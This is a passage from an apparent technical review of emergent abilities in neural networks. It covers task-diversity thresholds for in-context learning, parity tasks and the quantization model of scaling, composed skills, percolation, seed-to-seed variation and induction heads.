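The first sum runs over the M rules and the second over the examples.

The best method for new rules is ridge regression, which works for any rule from the bell curve:

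ŵ = (XᵀX + s²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here each row of X is one example's x, y is the list of answers, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is the noise variance s².

Suppose x is a single number, the memorizer has stored only the rules w = 0 and w = 2, and the true rule is w = 0.8. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.8, the memorizer estimates 0.34 and ridge regression estimates 0.64. After ten such examples, ridge regression estimates 0.78, but the memorizer's estimate has fallen to nearly zero, because the added examples shift almost all the weight to w = 0, the stored rule closer to 0.8.

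### The threshold in task diversity

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer performed like the memorizer: it did as well as possible on the training rules but poorly on new ones. With 1,024 rules, it beat the memorizer on new rules but fell short of ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression. The memorizer still did much worse on new rules, so the transformer's success was not just due to some stored rule always being close enough.

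Performance on new rules therefore improved gradually over a 500-fold range of M, but the effect of further training changed abruptly. When the researchers doubled or quadrupled the number of sequences, models trained on 1,024 to 16,384 rules moved away from ridge regression, while models trained on 32,768 or more moved closer to it. Raventós and colleagues extrapolate from this fourfold increase in data that, with unlimited sequences per rule, the gradual change would become a true jump somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules.

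The memorizer has the lowest possible training loss at every M, so the models above the threshold might have moved toward it with more training. To check this, the researchers trained a smaller, four-layer model for up to two million steps. With up to 1,024 rules, its predictions approached ridge regression and then turned back toward the memorizer, after a training time roughly proportional to the square root of M. This trend broke down with more than 1,024 rules. Above the model's threshold, which was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, its predictions kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

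The threshold also depends on the task and the model:

- **Dimension.** It was about 16,384 rules for D = 8, 32,768 for D = 16 and 65,536 for D = 32, or roughly 2,048 rules per dimension. The number of rules needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with D.
- **Regularization.** Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.
- **Model size.** Making the four-layer model deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the eight-layer model had no effect.

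A training set of 8,192 rules is above the four-layer model's threshold but below the eight-layer model's. Further training would make the smaller model better at new rules and the larger one better at memorizing, so extra capacity can delay the general ability in this experiment.

### A solvable version

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, simplify the transformer enough to calculate its errors. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, with no softmax step or feedforward layers. It adds up the products yx over the examples, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, and takes the dot product with the next x to predict its y. Training this matrix amounts to ridge regression with about d² parameters, where d is the number of values in each x.

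The theory lets d, the number of unknown weights in a rule, go to infinity. The number of examples per sequence and the number of training rules, k, grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences grows in proportion to d². Doubling d therefore doubles the examples per sequence and the rules, and quadruples the sequences. Estimating a rule takes on the order of d examples because it has d weights, and the d² parameters require on the order of d² sequences.

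Lu and colleagues measure memorization as the error on new rules minus the error on training rules. In the limit of long sequences and plentiful data, this gap falls linearly as k increases and reaches zero at k = d. As with the bias in linear regression, the model learns nothing about directions that its training rules do not cover. With d = 100, every new rule is a combination of the training rules once there are 100 of them. The transition is continuous, with a kink at k = d that becomes a smooth bend when sequences are shorter or there is less data.

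The error formulas are exact for infinite d, although parts of their derivation are plausible but not fully proven. Simulations with d = 100 matched the formulas. The researchers also trained transformers with softmax attention and feedforward layers at d = 20, 40 and 80. The gap again depended on the ratio k/d and nearly closed at a ratio somewhat below 1.

A threshold of one rule per dimension is far lower than 2,048, but the two numbers measure different things. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) points out that Lu's linear model cannot reproduce the memorizing solution exactly. That model needs only enough rules to cover every direction. The transformers in Raventós and colleagues' earlier experiment could store thousands of rules, and the researchers looked for the point at which more data no longer moved the transformers toward memorizing. Lu's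 full transformers could in principle have memorized too, but at d = 80 they had only 64,000 training sequences, which may be why they did not.

### Competition between two circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, investigated what sets such a threshold, using a different task. Their training sequences come from K Markov chains. Each chain moves among ten states, and a table of probabilities gives the chance of each next state from the current one. A two-layer transformer predicts the next state. The researchers found four phases:

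| Phase | How the model predicts the next state |
|---|---|
| G1 | From how often each state has occurred in the sequence |
| G2 | From which states have followed the current one in the sequence |
| M1 | By recognizing a stored chain from how often each state has occurred |
| M2 | By recognizing a stored chain from pairs of neighboring states |

The model's solution works for any chain in the two G phases, but only for the training chains in the two M phases. Every model soon enters G1. A model trained on few chains then moves to M1 and gradually to M2, while one trained on many changes abruptly to G2. The critical diversity K1*, about 94 chains, separates these two paths.

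The researchers located K1* by binary search, trying fewer chains when a model reached G2 and more when it did not. A model in G2 has an induction head, an attention pattern that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what came next. The researchers counted a model as having reached G2 if a measure of this pattern rose above 0.45 within 10,000 steps.

The change is sharp, in that models near the boundary developed either a strong induction head or almost none. Of 64 models trained on 94 chains with different seeds, some changed early and others had not changed after 50,000 steps. The lowest error that models reached on new chains also dropped sharply at K1*, so the result does not depend only on the cutoff of 0.45. Here a small increase in data diversity does make a model generalize instead of memorize, with no change to the model itself.

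Memorizing gives the lower training loss on both sides of this boundary. If training always found the solution with the lowest loss, models with slightly more than 94 chains would also memorize. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on which circuit develops first. Memorizing takes longer with more chains, but above K1* the number of chains hardly affects how long the induction head takes to form. The circuit that predicts better early in training gains more influence over the output, so the other receives weaker corrections and falls further behind.

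They tested this explanation by changing how quickly the model learns each circuit. In one experiment, they cut the learning rate for attention to the preceding state, which the induction head needs, to a tenth of normal. K1* roughly doubled, although they also trained these models for ten times as many steps. In the other, they gave the model the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, which makes memorizing faster, and K1* rose about tenfold. The first experiment is the cleaner test because it leaves the architecture and the loss of every possible solution unchanged, while the second also gives the model new information.

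A second threshold, K2*, depends on capacity. Between K1* and K2*, models learn the general method first but later switch to memorizing. The delay before this switch grows with K, and the researchers estimate by extrapolation that it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains that models memorize gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves stored chains lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. The threshold in the regression experiment resembles K2* more than K1*, since it also marks where longer training stops leading to memorization, and it rose with the size of the small model.

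### In-context learning that fades

In the switch from G2 to M2, the model learns the general method first and memorizes later, which is the reverse of grokking. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) also found the general method first and memorization later in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, which studied transformers that label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images and a ninth to label. In training, every character always had the same label, and some of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth. The model could therefore either copy the label from a matching image or recall it from memory. To test in-context learning, the researchers assigned the labels at random for each input, so only copying could work.

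Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. Deeper models lost in-context learning at about the same rate as shallower ones, but wider models lost it more slowly. A penalty on large weights could preserve it throughout training, but the model then memorized few labels or none. The researchers recommend testing in-context learning throughout training, since its disappearance can't be detected from the loss.

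Cagnetta and Christensen calculate when such a switch should happen in a simple model of text. Each document has one of D topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities for K words. The in-context method predicts each word from how often it has already occurred in the document. The specialized method identifies the topic and uses its stored probabilities. This requires estimating about DK numbers, which becomes worthwhile once the training text has more than about DK tokens. For 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 tokens, that is 16,384 tokens, or 128 documents, and ten times as many topics would require 1,280 documents. The in-context method involves only about K² numbers, or 1,024 here, however many topics there are. If there are enough topics, the in-context method appears first and the specialized method later replaces it.

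One-layer transformers followed both predictions without fitted constants. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that fading is inevitable as the data grow, unless limited parameters, regularization or a limited training budget prevents it. They also consider "memorizing" a misleading name for the later stage, because the model stores the topics rather than individual documents.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the general method is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one, so a model passes close to it on the way to memorizing. On this view, in-context learning is a form of underfitting, and the regression models above the threshold might also have turned back toward memorizing with enough training. The two-million-step runs make that less likely but cannot rule it out. If there is a capacity limit such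 as K2*, a model with too many tasks to store would never turn back. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that the outcome is determined by task diversity, with test loss rising during training when there are few tasks and falling steadily when there are many.

### One threshold or many in web text

The regression, Markov-chain and topic experiments each used a single family of equally common tasks, whereas web text mixes many kinds of tasks, some far more common than others. The regression threshold varied with dimension, model size and regularization, so there is little reason to expect one threshold for everything a language model can learn in context, and each family of tasks could have its own.

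Uneven frequencies would also spread out the change within a family. In the topic model, specializing in a topic takes about as many tokens on that topic as there are words in the vocabulary. If a topic's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the thousandth topic would reach this point only after 1,000 times as much text as the first. The model would store common topics early and keep using context for rare ones. The theory assumes equal frequencies, so this is an extrapolation, but Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues with the same outcome. When a few classes were common and many were rare, the network memorized the common ones and used context for the rare ones.

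In the experiments with handwritten characters, frequencies inversely proportional to rank delayed both the peak of in-context learning and its decline. When frequencies were more uneven, inversely proportional to the square of rank, in-context learning never appeared. Singh and colleagues suggest that the moderate skew of natural language and its large number of distinct items may explain why researchers had not documented fading in large language models, but they did not test such models. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that giving unusual tasks more weight in training helps a model select the right task but makes it generalize worse when training data are limited.

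According to *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), models learn tasks from most to least frequent, and larger models learn rarer ones. Average performance over many tasks could then rise smoothly with model size, even if models learned each task abruptly at a certain size. A test of one rare task could still show a jump.

The number of tasks alone would not be enough to predict these thresholds. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of diversity and again found a transition from a specialized solution to a general one. They also mapped how this measure and the number of tasks jointly affect the result. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that in-context learning arises predictably from ordinary training and that performance on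 any task depends on the whole collection of training tasks. But Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks.

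## Parity tasks and composed tasks: how skills combine

A model's average performance can improve smoothly even if it learns each rare task abruptly, because the sudden gains come at different times. But many tasks need several skills, and a model that lacks just one of them can fail the whole task. Parity tasks are convenient for studying both effects, because networks learn a single parity abruptly and researchers can combine parities freely.

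### One parity task

In a parity task, a network receives a string of random bits and must determine whether the number of ones among a few of them is odd or even. The network has to learn which bits matter. If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

Thirty examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right set, because any wrong set gives the right answer half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. Finding the right set by gradient descent takes far longer, much as in the hard phase of the two-valued perceptron. Flipping any one of the three hidden bits reverses the answer, so a network that uses two of them and ignores the third is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Partial credit would not reveal the network's progress either, because the answer is a single bit.

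At each step, gradient descent changes a weight according to how much the change would improve the answers. Until the network finds the hidden bits, this signal is almost the same for a bit that counts as for one that doesn't. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, calculated the difference for a simple neuron. With b bits, h of which count, the difference shrinks as b^(−(h−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows as b^(h−1). For four hidden bits, a string twice as long takes eight times as many examples.

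The researchers then trained two-layer networks, small transformers and several less common designs on strings of 10 to 30 bits, including two to four hidden bits. In almost all designs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell quickly. Every training step used new examples, so the networks could not have memorized their training data first, as networks do in grokking.

### Progress during the plateau

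Barak and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that the network finds the right bits by random search, even though the long plateau suggests it. A random search has the same chance of success at every step, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. If wider networks were searching more places at once, they should also find the answer proportionally faster, but beyond a certain width the extra neurons hardly helped.

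The weights in fact changed steadily during the plateau. To explain why this had no visible effect, the researchers analyzed an idealized network that multiplies several weighted sums, each over its own group of bits with one hidden bit in it. With three groups, the weight of each hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two hidden bits' weights, and the remaining weights stay where they are. If all weights start at 1, those of the hidden bits follow w = 1/(1 − t), where t is the share of the run that has passed and the run ends when the formula reaches infinity. With 10,000 bits in each group, this gives:

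| Share of the run | Weight of each hidden bit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 97% | 33 | 49% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 333 | 0.1% |

The 9,999 other bits in a group add noise with a typical size of 100. This noise obscures the hidden bit until that bit's weight approaches 100, and the answers don't improve much until all three weights are near that size. The weights also grow faster as they get larger, so most of the growth happens at the end.

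In real networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Unlike restricted loss in modular addition, this measure does not require knowing the network's method. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern on other algorithmic tasks, again without repeated data. Internal features develop gradually before the model suddenly masters the whole task.

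### Many tasks of unequal frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 parity tasks at once. Each task depended on its own three hidden bits among the same 100, and extra input bits showed which task to solve. The most common task came up far more often than the rarest. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common tasks. The average loss over all tasks fell smoothly, roughly along a power law.

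*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 parity tasks, in which the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on a typical single task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar separate drops in a small transformer that learned 16 parities together.

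Michaud and colleagues propose that language models learn in the same way. Their quantization model assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. It learns them in order of use, and the k-th most common one is useful on a share of examples

p_k = k^−(a+1)/Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each example needs one skill, and that a missing skill always costs the same extra loss c. A model with the first n skills then pays c on every example that needs a later one, so its extra loss is

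c (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (c/Z) ∫ k^−(a+1) dk = c n^−a/(aZ)

with the integral running from n to infinity. The loss that remains after n skills therefore falls as n^−a. For a = 0.4, the value in the experiment with 500 tasks, and an unlimited supply of skills, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Examples that need a missing skill | Examples that need the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1.3% |
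| 100 | 13% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.002% |

The thousandth skill takes the model from guessing to perfect on its own task, but it improves only one example in 50,000.

To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters then hold ten times as many skills, and the extra loss falls as N^−a, or by a factor of 2.5 for a = 0.4. For data, they assume that the training set must contain a fixed number of examples of a skill for the model to learn it. The thousandth skill is 25 times as rare as the hundredth, so learning it takes 25 times as much data. The number of skills learned, n, therefore grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the extra loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). Ten times as much data reduces the extra loss by a factor of only 1.9. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn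 a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Even on the parity tasks, the measured exponents did not exactly match these predictions. The loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, partly because the networks learned rare tasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually underestimates this exponent. The original model also treats parameters and data as separate limits, although in practice developers can trade one for the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same assumptions to derive a formula in which parameters and data together determine the number of learned skills.

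### Evidence from language models

To test the idea on real text, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. They excluded the largest model, which did not fit the trend, and found that loss fell as a power law in parameter count with an exponent of 0.083. If the quantization model is right, how often a skill is used should fall with its rank k as k^−1.083.

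Nobody has a list of a language model's skills, so the researchers had to look for them. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how training on each one would change the model's parameters. Tokens that would change them in similar ways went into the same group, on the theory that the model uses the same internal mechanism to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one where the model had to continue a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08.

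The researchers put the uncertainty of that slope at 0.2 or more, so the two numbers are compatible, but many other values would be too. The exponent of 0.083 describes the whole loss, while the corrected Chinchilla fit first subtracts the unavoidable part and has an exponent of 0.348. That would imply a slope of −1.35, which is also within the uncertainty. When the researchers tried their method on the parity tasks, where they had set the slope to −1.4, it returned about −1.1.

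The losses on individual tokens also fit poorly with the idea that a model either has a skill or lacks it. On the parity tasks, losses split into two groups, one for learned tasks and one for the rest, but losses on real text don't split this way. For some tokens the loss drops at one model size, but more often it drops at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, which would explain the gradual curves. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sudden drop in loss would count as evidence of one skill and a gradual one as evidence of several.

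### A solvable version

The quantization model takes for granted that a network learns each skill abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the shape of the learning curve from a simplified network in which the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters. Each parameter grows faster when the other is larger, so progress is slow at first, speeds up, and then levels off near the target. With a constant r for the learning rate and the size of the target, a skill that starts at a fraction s of full strength reaches, after time t,

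1/(1 + (1/s − 1) exp(−r p_k t))

The frequency p_k changes only how fast a skill is learned. A skill that is half as common follows the same curve but takes twice as long to reach any given strength. If s is 0.1 percent, reaching 95 percent of full strength takes about 2.5 times as long as reaching 5 percent. The rise is therefore steep but continuous, and it is equally steep for every skill on a logarithmic time axis.

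Nam and colleagues tested the theory on a two-layer network learning five parity tasks. They fitted one constant to how the network learned a single task, then predicted when it would learn each of the five. They did this separately for training time, amount of data and network width, and the predictions were close in all three cases. The constants for data and width mean that a skill needed about 800 examples and about 4 neurons. A transformer also learned the tasks at times proportional to k^(a+1), as the theory predicts.

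The theory gives the same exponents as the quantization model for time, data and parameters, and adds one for compute. With a fixed compute budget, it is best to train just long enough to learn the last skill the model has room for. That takes time proportional to N^(a+1), so compute grows as N^(a+2) and the extra loss falls as C^(−a/(a+2)).

Skills in the real network took longer to reach full strength than the theory predicted, and they appeared more abruptly as data increased. Results also varied a lot between narrow networks, some of which used their few neurons for a rare skill and missed a more common one. The theory's most important limitation for composed tasks is that it does not allow skills to affect one another.

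### Skills that must all be present

If a task needs m skills and a model has each one independently with probability q, the model can do the task with probability q^m. This has the same form as p^L, the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right, but here the product comes from the task itself rather than the scoring rule.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this in an image generator. They trained a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures showed large red circles, along with large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles, which each differ from a large red circle in one property. The model never saw a small blue triangle, which differs from a large red circle in all three properties.

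The model first learned the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from large red circles in two properties, and finally, around the 40th pass through the data, small blue triangles. The researchers used simple classifiers to estimate three probabilities for each picture: that its shape, its color and its size were right. The average of the three rose gradually, while their product rose suddenly. The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes early on but kept making them red, so the product stayed low until it learned to change the color.

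Okawa and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. If a model has a fixed chance p of acquiring each skill at every step, it has all m of them after t steps with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^m. With p at 1 percent, the chance of having the full set rises as follows:

| Skills needed | Steps until 10% | Steps until 50% | Steps until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
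| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

Going from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the number of steps by about 22 for one skill, 2.9 for ten and 1.8 for a hundred, so the curve gets much steeper on a logarithmic axis as the task combines more skills. This is mainly because the wait before the rise gets longer. The rise itself also takes slightly longer, at 219, 296 and 306 steps.

The experiment's results partly held for photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair color as the properties. New combinations mostly appeared in the expected order, but one appeared before the model had learned all the combinations in its training data.

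How skills combine also affects whether a tester can see partial progress. Minniti and colleagues built 32 tasks that each combined a separate parity with one shared by all the tasks. The answer was no if both parities were odd and yes otherwise. A network that has learned only the task's own parity can determine the answer whenever that parity is even, but does no better than chance in the other half of cases. The loss fell to half a bit, stayed there, and fell again once the network had learned the shared parity. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes composed tasks that ask for the parity of all the hidden bits of two simpler tasks together. A network that has learned only one of the two parities does no better than chance on these tasks, so the loss would show no intermediate step.

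### Percolation in a formal language

Combining skills can also have a sharp effect when no particular skill is missing. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes. In natural language, a class might be humans, with entities such as "man" and "lawyer" and properties such as "stoic." A sentence could link an entity only to properties of its own class, and the training text contained 15 percent of these permitted pairs. The model had to write valid sentences, unscramble others, and build sentences around given words.

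The model learned in three phases. Within about 100 steps, its sentences were grammatical. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects and objects could go with which verbs, going from almost no correct sentences to almost all, and soon afterward it got better at the other two tasks. Much later, at around 10,000 steps, it began improving at matching entities with descriptions. Its score on that task eventually reached 30 to 35 percent. The researchers estimated that a model that had only memorized pairs could have scored no more than 20 percent, so this one must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

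They explain this last phase with a graph that has a point for every entity and every property, and a line for every pair in the text so far. If the text has mentioned a stoic man, a walking man and a walking lawyer, a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic," and the model can infer that lawyers may be stoic. With few lines, the graph consists of small separate clusters and allows few such inferences. As lines are added at random, most points soon join one large cluster, a change physicists call percolation.

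The threshold follows from counting. Let p be the probability of a line between any entity and any property of a class. A line that leads to a property continues, on average, to about p × (number of entities) further entities, and each of those leads to about p × (number of properties) further properties. The cluster keeps growing if the product of these two numbers is greater than 1, which happens when

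p > 1/√(entities × properties)

A class in this language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs, so the threshold is about 400 pairs, or 0.25 percent. The transition is continuous. Just above the threshold, the share of points in the large cluster grows from zero in proportion to the distance from the threshold.

Since the number of pairs in the text grows with training, the theory predicts that the third phase should start at a time proportional to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the wait. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and rescaled the time axis by that square root, the starting points for descriptions lined up. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the wait grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties made it eight times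 as long. They have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

The fit supports the square-root scaling more than the threshold itself. Each of the 10,000 or so steps before the third phase used a batch of sentences, so the model had probably seen many more pairs than percolation requires. The theory also allows inference along paths of any length, which a small transformer is unlikely to be able to do.

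### Averages across tasks and products within them

When a model learns independent skills at different times, their average forms a smooth curve, but the model can't do a task that needs all of them until it has learned the last one. The same model's average loss can therefore fall smoothly while its performance on a particular composed task goes from failure to success over a short range.

The average loss can also fall smoothly when skills depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues consider a few general skills with a growing number of more specialized skills built on them. The loss still follows a power law if the use of skills falls fast enough as their number grows. They also found that the training data can affect whether a network uses these dependencies. The network learned simpler tasks first when the tasks composed from them were about as common, but when the composed tasks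 were five times as common, it mostly learned those first, apparently by a more direct route.

Language models seem to learn composed tasks after their parts. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training on 53 simple tasks and 38 composed ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running," and a composed one to turn it into "RUNNING." Composed tasks mostly passed a fixed accuracy threshold later than their parts, which is unsurprising when only an exact answer counts. A more informative finding is that different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Composed tasks that involved spelling a word backward usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training.

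The product q^m seems to better describe a single long task for an agent, a model that works through a series of actions such as finding a bug, changing the code and running the tests. But q^m doesn't account for the fact that an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each right 90 percent of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it succeeds in 0.5 percent of attempts. If it notices half of them and can retry each of those steps once, it succeeds in 6 percent, and if it notices all of them, in 61 percent. Gradual improvement in checking its own work, a skill that many long tasks share, could therefore produce steep gains on those tasks at about the same time. A benchmark that mixes tasks of very different lengths would show a more gradual rise, because the short tasks would become feasible first.

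### Whether real skills are discrete and independent

The product also assumes that skills are independent. If a model has each of ten independent skills with probability 0.8, it has all ten with probability of about 0.11. If the same improvement in training tends to bring several skills at once, the probability is higher, up to 0.8 if all ten always arrive together. In that case, a composed task would improve no more steeply than its parts. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills probably depend on one another, and Liu and colleagues add that people often cannot interpret the skills found by analyzing a model after training.

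Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete, and they concede that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process. A smooth average loss is not evidence for either view, since it would look the same if every skill improved gradually. A steep rise on a composed task is also inconclusive, because q^m rises steeply even when q improves gradually. The best evidence for discrete skills in language models is that the loss on a minority of tokens drops at a single model size, but with only one training run at each size, some of those drops may be noise. The researchers suggest training several models of each size from different random seeds to see whether the loss still drops suddenly when averaged over seeds.

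## Retraining the same model: chance and attention patterns

Most charts of ability against model size show one training run per size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. Every run depends on a random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights and usually the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small models with up to 250 different seeds. On some skills the runs split into two groups, one that had the skill and one that lacked it. Larger models were usually more likely to have the skill.

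### Two hundred runs at each size

Their main experiment tested whether transformers that had learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits could also add 40-digit numbers. The researchers separately varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer, each from 1 to 12. Each attention head computes its own attention pattern. They trained 200 models of each size.

At the smallest sizes, every run failed on 40 digits. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or two heads per layer. Above that point, the share of runs with at least 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped at a larger size. Zhao and colleagues treat the size at which successful runs first appear as the minimum capacity for the skill. A chart with one run per size would often overestimate this minimum,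 because most runs just above it still fail.

The average score can rise smoothly even when the typical run's score jumps. Suppose, for example, that a run scores 90 percent if it learns a skill and 5 percent if it doesn't, and that the share of runs that learn it rises evenly from 10 to 90 percent over six model sizes.

| Model size | Successful runs | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
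| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 42% | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 58% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 74% | 68% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model per size sees only scores of 5 or 90 percent. There is a 44 percent chance that the scores show a single jump, at any size from the second to the sixth, and a 55 percent chance that they fall at least once as the models grow.

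The researchers found both kinds of curve in a counting task, where models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers were tested on sequences of 60. Scores jumped at a certain model size with one seed and rose almost steadily with another. As the models got wider, the mean score also fell over part of the range before rising again. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the mean fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

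Exact scoring might have created the two groups, as it created some of the jumps on BIG-Bench, so the researchers rescored the models by the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. The addition runs still formed two groups. On the counting task, the failing runs were more spread out, but a separate group was still visible at the sizes where the split had been clearest.

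### Answer formats and grammar

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

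When 5 percent of the data were exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored at or above roughly 25 percent, the level of guessing. At 10 percent, one group of runs stayed near zero and the other scored 25 percent or more. A model that scores near zero is not giving valid answers, so the groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned the format of a multiple-choice exam, and much less in knowledge of the subjects.

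The loss on the exam answers also formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a distribution with a single peak. The training loss did have a single peak, so the seeds had not simply produced better and worse language models. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored at or above chance in every run on the 10 percent mixture. But the researchers trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

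In the third experiment, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, again with 80 seeds per setting. "The dog that isn't barking is hungry" should become "Is the dog that isn't barking hungry?" A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb and gives "Isn't the dog that barking is hungry?" The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one, and the researchers tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different results.

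Models with three layers scored around 70 percent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, and some scored zero. The larger models were more consistent, but in some runs they consistently applied the wrong rule. Longer training would not necessarily help those runs, because the wrong rule also fits every question in the training data.

### How an induction head works

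These experiments don't show how successful and unsuccessful runs differ internally. One likely difference is the attention pattern, and the best-understood example is the induction head from the Markov-chain experiments. Suppose "Marie" and "Curie" are each a single token, and a text that has already mentioned Marie Curie reaches "Marie" again.

1. In an early layer, one head makes every token draw on the token just before it. The information stored at "Curie" now includes the fact that "Marie" came before it.
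2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the new "Marie" with the information stored at each earlier position. The best match is "Curie," so that position gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies "Curie" into the prediction, which makes it more probable as the next token.

The second head needs the first head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this method. The method works for any pair of tokens, and researchers usually test for it with a random sequence repeated once.

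Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 2 percent of the way through a large model's training. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during the same period, then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. The change also produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Most new skills affect too few tokens to do this.

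Two experiments suggest that the heads caused the improvement. Removing them from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Changing the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token directly made one-layer models improve abruptly too, and deeper models improve earlier. For large models, the only evidence is that the heads appeared around the same time as the improvement, based on about 15 checkpoints per run.

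Models of very different sizes went through this change at about the same point, so a chart of finished models with two or more layers would show no jump.

### Abrupt but predictable

The timing of induction heads depends little on chance. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training steps before they start to form:

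steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

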